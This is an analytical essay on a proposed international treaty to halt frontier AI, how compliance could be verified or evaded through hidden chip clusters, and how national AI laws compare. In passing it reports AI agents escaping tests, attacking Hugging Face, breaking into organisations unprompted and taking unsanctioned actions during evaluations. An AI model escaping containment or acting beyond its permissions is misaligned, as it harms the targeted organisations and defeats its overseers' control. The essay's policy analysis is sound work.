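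The treaty would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across many sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

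A country that suspects a violation can demand an explanation within five days and then ask the council for a "challenge inspection" of a specific site. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up chips. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. That member must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other members agree not to retaliate. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

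The council's consensus requirement undermines this procedure in the most important case, because China and the United States could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that none has ever taken place. A better rule would let either power order inspections in the other without its consent. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would still prevent harassment.

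### How inspectors would check

No single method would reveal every violation, so the treaty combines several:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Does the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Chips that disappear between factory and data centre | Chips made before tracking began | Mostly, if factories admit inspectors |
| Searching for existing chips | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller or deliberately hidden sites | Yes, for large sites |
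| Inspecting data centres | Missing or extra chips | Sites nobody has found | Yes |
| Checking what chips do | Banned training on declared chips | Banned research by permitted models | Partly |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but the results are uncertain |

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would also need access to China's growing domestic chip industry.

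Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Investigators who know who owns a chip still may not know where it is.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of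 what satellites can find rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Once inside a data centre, inspectors can count chips by their serial numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also suggests comparing the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If a site declared 10,000 H100s but used 12 megawatts instead of the expected 10, the difference could power about 2,000 undeclared chips.

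Inspectors must then distinguish training from running a finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that patterns in power use may reveal the difference. Training also requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent large training runs while still letting existing models run. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the work the operator has declared. If 5% of the declared entries were false, 60 reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

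Monitoring devices built into chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. Under the treaty, a data centre would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

Restrictions on research depend more on people than on machines. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies, and AI systems that check code for banned methods. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. Whistleblowers could receive money, and asylum for themselves and their families. A US programme pays people who report securities violations 10–30% of the penalties collected,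 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the limit

A training run on 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 11.7 days if it used half of the chips' capacity. Each H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision that developers can use for training. At half capacity, 1,000 of them perform 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 8.55 × 10²² per day.

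Scher and colleagues plan their search around how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limit. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days to reach the limit, so authorities should find it in time. But the plan allows ten days to find a cluster of 9,000, which could reach the limit in 1.3 days. The smallest clusters could remain unregistered for up to two years, although the treaty text requires countries to register them all within 120 days.

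Training a model at the limit would not by itself make it dangerous, since many existing models used more compute. The table also shows how long a hidden cluster would need for a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times California's threshold. The last column shows how long the cluster would need to train an equally capable model if algorithms kept improving for two years.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Same capability after two years of better algorithms |
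|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 800 years | 89 years |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 12.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 468 days | 52 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 47 days | 5 days |

The last column assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years, so nobody would have to report the training run. The technical body could keep lowering its limits, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

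A higher limit would give inspectors more time to find secret training runs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. But this limit would let developers legally train much more capable models, so it is safe only if those models are safe.

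### Inspectors, a joint laboratory or sabotage

A treaty could also give the leading role to an independent agency. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI agency could use similar tools to enforce MIRI's ban, or it could allow frontier development under a common safety standard. The second option would be easier for governments to accept, but it would require a reliable test of whether a model is safe, and no such test exists yet.

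The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and did the same. A treaty that fails a few times can still be worthwhile if each failure adds only one nuclear state. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI fears, one failure of an AI treaty would be too many. The IAEA also has no army and must refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

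Countries could also build advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would not have to race each other, and they could share the benefits. But they would still have to find secret laboratories elsewhere, so the consortium would need most of the same inspections. It would also put the most dangerous model and the people able to misuse it in one place. A member could leave with the knowledge it had gained and restart the race.

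A joint laboratory would not know how to control a superintelligence either. Scher and colleagues therefore see a globally monitored project as a possible step after a halt, once researchers have solved that problem. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety methods could start earlier, because its members would lose little by sharing the results.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to restrain each other even without a treaty. A rival that built a superintelligence could lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would discourage others from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks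 to destroying data centres.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite two precedents for such sabotage, the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But they add that deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this kind of deterrence with the nuclear stand-off, but a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a training run that is about to produce superintelligence. A state could attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one that used better algorithms on fewer chips.

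*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to war. If developers learned to protect their data centres from cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. MIRI's treaty also relies on the threat of attack as a last resort, but has the advantage of giving a state inspection reports and a chance to ask questions before it decides to attack.

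### The objections and MIRI's answers

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose working towards it in stages, starting with joint declarations and hotlines, then moving to advance notice of large training runs and trials of verification. The US–China dialogue and incident channel announced in September 2026 resemble the early stages, but a country can accept a hotline without ever agreeing to stop training.

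Delay also makes the treaty harder to design. Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. They warned that once a model is dangerous to run, inspectors must control what it does as well as how developers train it. The treaty allows existing models to keep running, and some of these have already broken into other organisations' systems. Scher also expects AI systems to be doing much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A permitted model could then work on banned research, and small models on consumer computers would be especially hard to detect.

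Another objection is that a government could cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine the extreme case of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and observers can track most of them. Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule underwater. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites or data centres disguised as factories more likely.

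Verification would mainly give governments time to discover a secret AI programme, rather than certainty that none exists. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would take over a year to complete a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, during which an employee might talk or a spy might notice the electricity use. Two years of progress in algorithms would cut that time to 52 days, so the treaty's chance of catching a secret programme depends heavily on its research ban.

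Scher and colleagues call a ban on teaching and publishing AI research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They fear sudden advances as well as steady improvement in algorithms. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. They also worry about new kinds of AI that need few chips. US law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, but whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. A ban on AI research would face the same constitutional challenge.

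It would also be difficult to enforce. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, few enough that the treaty lets researchers keep them undeclared. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips.

A ban could still be effective even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort to 1–10% of its current level. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10%, a hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of 4.2. This estimate is speculative, and AI systems could replace many of the researchers who stopped.

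A central authority could also abuse its power. The council could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. Either power could refuse to approve a competitor's training run for commercial reasons, and governments could use the monitoring of researchers to target critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that people can control. Otherwise, the treaty could create a new danger. Giving other countries a vote on amendments and letting developers appeal refusals would reduce that danger.

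Finally, a halt would give up benefits. People could still use existing models and develop AI for particular purposes, including medicine, but they might lose treatments that only more capable general systems would discover. If AI would halve the death rate, as in Jones's model, a 20-year halt would lead to 800 million more deaths, the same as the expected number from a 10% chance that everyone alive today dies. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. On these assumptions, a 20-year halt would save as many lives as it lost only if it removed the entire risk. Counting future generations makes the halt look much better, as does assuming that specialised AI could deliver some of the medical benefits. The halt looks worse if the risk is well below 10%, or if researchers still do not know how to build a superintelligence safely after 20 years.

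## How do existing national policies measure up?

No international limit on AI development is in force, so protection against catastrophe still depends mainly on each country's own rules. Three studies from the second half of 2026 compare national policies, working mainly from published documents. None of them measures whether the policies make people safer.

### Grading a policy on paper

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a grading method designed for eight jurisdictions: China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. An assessor first lists all the official documents that were in force or adopted on a chosen date, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets, so that no one judges a country by its most flattering document.

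The assessor then scores the whole collection from 1 to 5 on dozens of narrow points. A 1 means a proper search found no provision, and a 2 means the government mentions the issue but commits to nothing specific. A 3 is for a concrete but incomplete provision, a 4 for a clear one, and a 5 for one that also settles details such as who acts and how. The assessor leaves a point unscored if the documents are unavailable or nobody can translate them reliably.

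The points come from 25 criteria in five categories, and each category is worth 20% of the total. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored the eight jurisdictions, so their work does not show whether governments do better on innovation than on severe risk. They give illustrative scores only for legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act get a 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework gets a 2.

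The equal weights are a problem for anyone interested in catastrophe. Suppose an assessor gave two invented countries these scores:

| Category | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 4 | 3.5 |
| Comprehensiveness and scope | 4 | 3.5 |
| User rights and protection | 4 | 3 |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 4.5 | 3 |
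| **Total with equal weights** | **3.6** | **3.5** |
| **Total with 60% on risk governance, 10% on each other category** | **2.55** | **4.0** |

Country A has almost no protection against severe risk and still comes out ahead on equal weights.

The weights of individual points make this worse. A mechanism for overriding or shutting down an AI system counts for 1% of the total, while identifying areas where AI could benefit society counts for 1.3%. An implementation plan counts for 3.3%, four times as much as legal force. Turning voluntary guidance into a statute would raise a government's score for legal force from 2 to 5, but its total by only 0.025 points.

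Prabhakar and colleagues know that a total can hide a weakness, so they tell readers to start with the category scores. They also let researchers choose other weights if they announce them in advance. A study of advanced models, for example, could put more weight on testing and intervention. These are sensible precautions, but ministers and newspapers will probably quote the total. Averaging is also a poor way to judge protection against catastrophe, because excellent privacy rules don't make up for having no power to stop a dangerous model.

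### What most governments lack

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers at Chinese institutions did most of the writing, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, though one of the two co-leaders is at the University of Cambridge. The report says it is not a ranking. It counts how many countries have "relatively stable arrangements" of each kind:

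| Arrangement | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards work | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limiting what a deployed system may do | 5 |

Governments have taken most of the measures that require meetings and documents, but far fewer of those they would need during an emergency. The 13 high-income countries in the sample are better prepared overall than the other 11.

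Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked more closely at legal force. They covered jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy AI. They included the EU because the French developer Mistral falls below their compute threshold for a frontier model.

They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft laws one provision at a time and coded them in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in an area, they recorded that too.

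Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 have them in all four, but only five have more than one provision in each area. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Bans apply to uses of AI nearly four times as often as to a system's capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

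The conference's figures look better partly because a country can have a stable arrangement that binds nobody. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models expertly but cannot delay a release.

It is debatable whether countries without frontier developers should try to regulate models at all. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks these countries cannot constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI. They also cite a dispute about whether European rules protect people elsewhere. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra safety documents only for Europe. But if a rule requires changes to the model itself, such as securing or retraining it, making a separate version for each market is expensive, so other countries may benefit too.

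### China's many rules

China had no general AI law as of mid-August 2026, but it had binding rules on recommendation algorithms (since 2022), deepfakes and public generative AI services (since 2023), and labels for synthetic content (since 2025). If a generative AI service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with regulators. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that deal specifically with AI took effect in January 2026.

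These rules mostly cover prohibited content, personal data and fraud. A model could refuse every forbidden political question and still be very good at breaking into a power company's network. Prabhakar and colleagues also note that the generative AI rules apply to public services, not to internal research and use. If a Chinese company's test agents escaped as OpenAI's did in July, those rules probably wouldn't cover the model behind them.

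Chinese development policy resembles the American and British plans in its ambition. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy and targets more than 70% use of smart devices and agents by 2027.

The government's main statement on severe risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, it covers risks within the technology, risks from its use and wider knock-on effects, and has a separate scheme for managing agents. The 2025 version had already warned that AI could help with weapons and that humans could lose control of it. The framework is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

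Chinese emergency law divides a crisis into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese AI rules already required pre-deployment assessments and incident reports, but that emergency preparedness was underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks, with safeguards that apply once a model reaches a dangerous capability. This would strengthen the first two phases and bring China's rules closer to those of California and the EU. The paper predates version 3.0 of the voluntary framework, but that version does not create the legal duty they recommend.

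China may be able to stop a dangerous system faster than its written rules suggest, because the state has great informal power over companies. Outsiders can't easily check how it uses that power. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that information about enforcement is more public in some sectors than in others, which makes China hard to compare with countries where courts publish their decisions.

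### South Korea's statute and its neighbours' guidance

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by uses that could affect life, safety or basic rights, and "high-performance" AI, which it defines partly by training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations. The high-performance rules matter most for catastrophic risk. They require developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to prepare for safety incidents. Some foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country whom officials can contact.

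The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in in about half a minute. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year. The Act therefore depends on companies wanting good relations with the Korean government.

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but it cannot fine anyone. Singapore uses voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents published in January 2026. India's guidelines of November 2025 are also voluntary and propose an incident database and an AI safety institute. Such guidance is quick to update and useful to companies that want to be careful, but it offers little protection against those that don't.

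### Eight policies on six tests

The table below applies the six tests to eight governments as of late November 2026. "Law" means a binding rule meets at least part of the test, even if it takes effect later. "Voluntary" means the protection depends on cooperation. Only law can meet the third test. The sixth requires some arrangement with another country that has frontier developers, because being able to fine a foreign company does not help much when a catastrophe begins abroad.

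| Policy | Names the hazard | Reaches where it arises | Binds developers | Independent check | Can stop a system | Holds across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Voluntary: weapons, cyberattacks, unintended hacking | Voluntary: Accord covers training | Unmet: no safety duties | Voluntary: government tests, company auditors | Unmet: only a borrowed export power | Voluntary: incident channel with China |
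| California | Law: defines catastrophic risk | Law: covers internal use | Law: up to $1 million per violation | Unmet: no required audit | Unmet: no power to suspend | Unmet: no foreign partner |
| New York | Law: targets catastrophic harm | Law: applies once training starts | Law: up to $3 million for repeat violations | Unmet: oversight office, but no required audit | Unmet: no power to suspend | Unmet: no foreign partner |
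| Illinois | Law: targets catastrophic harm | Law: applies once training starts | Law: required safeguards | Law: annual audits from 2028 | Unmet: no power to suspend | Unmet: no foreign partner |
| EU | Law: systemic risk | Law: some testing during training | Law: up to 3% of revenue | Law: Commission can appoint experts | Law: Commission can order a recall | Voluntary: network of safety institutes |
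| UK | Voluntary: through its institute | Voluntary: some tests before release | Unmet: no bill yet | Voluntary: through its institute | Unmet: no power to suspend | Voluntary: network of safety institutes |
| China | Voluntary: safety framework | Voluntary: binding rules start with public services | Law: mostly on content and data | Law: state review of some public services | Law: can suspend a service for violations | Voluntary: incident channel with the US |
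| South Korea | Voluntary: 2024 Seoul statement | Law: risk management throughout a system's life | Law: up to about $20,000 | Voluntary: through its institute | Law: can order a violation to stop | Voluntary: network of safety institutes |

The EU meets five of the six tests by law, more than any other jurisdiction. No jurisdiction meets the sixth by law, and the US federal government and the UK meet none of them by law.

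An American developer has to follow both federal and state rules, so it is more tightly regulated than the federal row alone shows. Once audits begin in Illinois in 2028, a large developer with users in all three states will face binding rules on the first four tests. But Congress could remove much of this protection with a single preemption clause.

### Which marks are open to dispute

The marks for China are the most doubtful. Its developers have binding duties and regulators review some of their services, but mainly to address harms other than catastrophic risk. If only duties aimed at catastrophic risk counted, China would lose its "Law" marks for binding developers and for independent checks, and its marks would be closer to Britain's than to the EU's.

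The table marks the US federal government as not meeting the test for stopping a system. In June 2026 it got two Anthropic models switched off within hours, which the EU has never done, but the order relied on a law written for another purpose. A reader who cares mostly about results could count the test as met.

The EU's mark for addressing the hazard where it arises is generous, since most of its duties begin when a model goes on sale. China's and South Korea's marks for stopping a system are also generous, because officials there can act against a company that breaks the rules, but a dangerous model may not break any. In South Korea, a high-performance system can stay on the market if its developer has met the Act's requirements.

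Two laws with the same mark can also differ greatly in strength, as the fines in the third column show. Even the stronger laws have gaps that the table doesn't show. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of incident reporting in California and the EU that found no way to report related incidents together when each is too small to report alone. If an agent made 50 minor break-ins in a month, each might fall below the reporting threshold, even though together they would be an obvious warning.

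### Has any of this reduced the risk?

Nobody has shown that a country whose policy passes more of these tests is less likely to suffer or cause an AI catastrophe. The laws are new. SB 53 and South Korea's Act took effect in January 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect that August, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

Waiting to see whether a law works will not help much, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the annual chance of one is 1% and a law halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is then about 95% with the law and 90% without it, so a catastrophe-free decade is almost no evidence that the law works. A catastrophe-free record would have to last about 600 years to be 20 times more likely with the law than without it.

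Smaller incidents are more common, but the counts are hard to interpret. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. AI use and press interest also grew during that time, so the increase doesn't show that each system became more dangerous. A good reporting law could even make a country look worse by revealing hidden incidents.

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law did not prevent that attack, but it may have prevented others that nobody knows about. There is no good comparison group, because the same few developers are subject to the rules in California and Europe at the same time. If they became more careful in 2027, the cause could be the laws, the shock of the July attack or better security tools.

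Researchers could learn more by measuring what happens before a disaster, such as how long a developer takes to notice an escaped agent or how often agents attack real systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If the institute repeated the same tests every year on each developer's newest model, the results would show whether safeguards were keeping up with capabilities, but they would not prove that a particular law was the reason.

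### Has light regulation worked so far?

Supporters of light regulation can point out that the US has the most successful AI industry but no general federal AI law. Prabhakar and colleagues cite figures showing that US private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK. They also report that the price of equally capable AI fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024, before any of the main laws on frontier models applied. This made AI tools newly affordable for many people and small firms.

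Supporters can also point to the safety record. There has been no AI catastrophe, and the known damage from the Hugging Face attack was modest. Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused risky work in 2026 without a court order. The EU, which regulates most heavily, decided to postpone part of its Act. Someone who opposed new rules in 2023 because the costs were certain and the benefits uncertain can reasonably think that events have not proved them wrong.

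Light regulation does not reliably attract investment, though, so the evidence on growth is weaker than it looks. Like the United States, Britain has no AI statute, yet its private AI investment in 2024 was about $65 per person, compared with about $320 in the United States. The United States also has more venture capital, larger technology companies and a long head start. China has many more binding AI rules than Britain, yet assessments from mid-2026 put its best systems only about three to eight months behind the leading American ones.

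The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. Even if the risk were 5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of getting through three years without one. For long periods in those years, models could also do much less than they can now. In late 2025 the leading experts still thought AI systems lacked the abilities to cause a real loss of control, but within a year agents had broken into several organisations without being told to.
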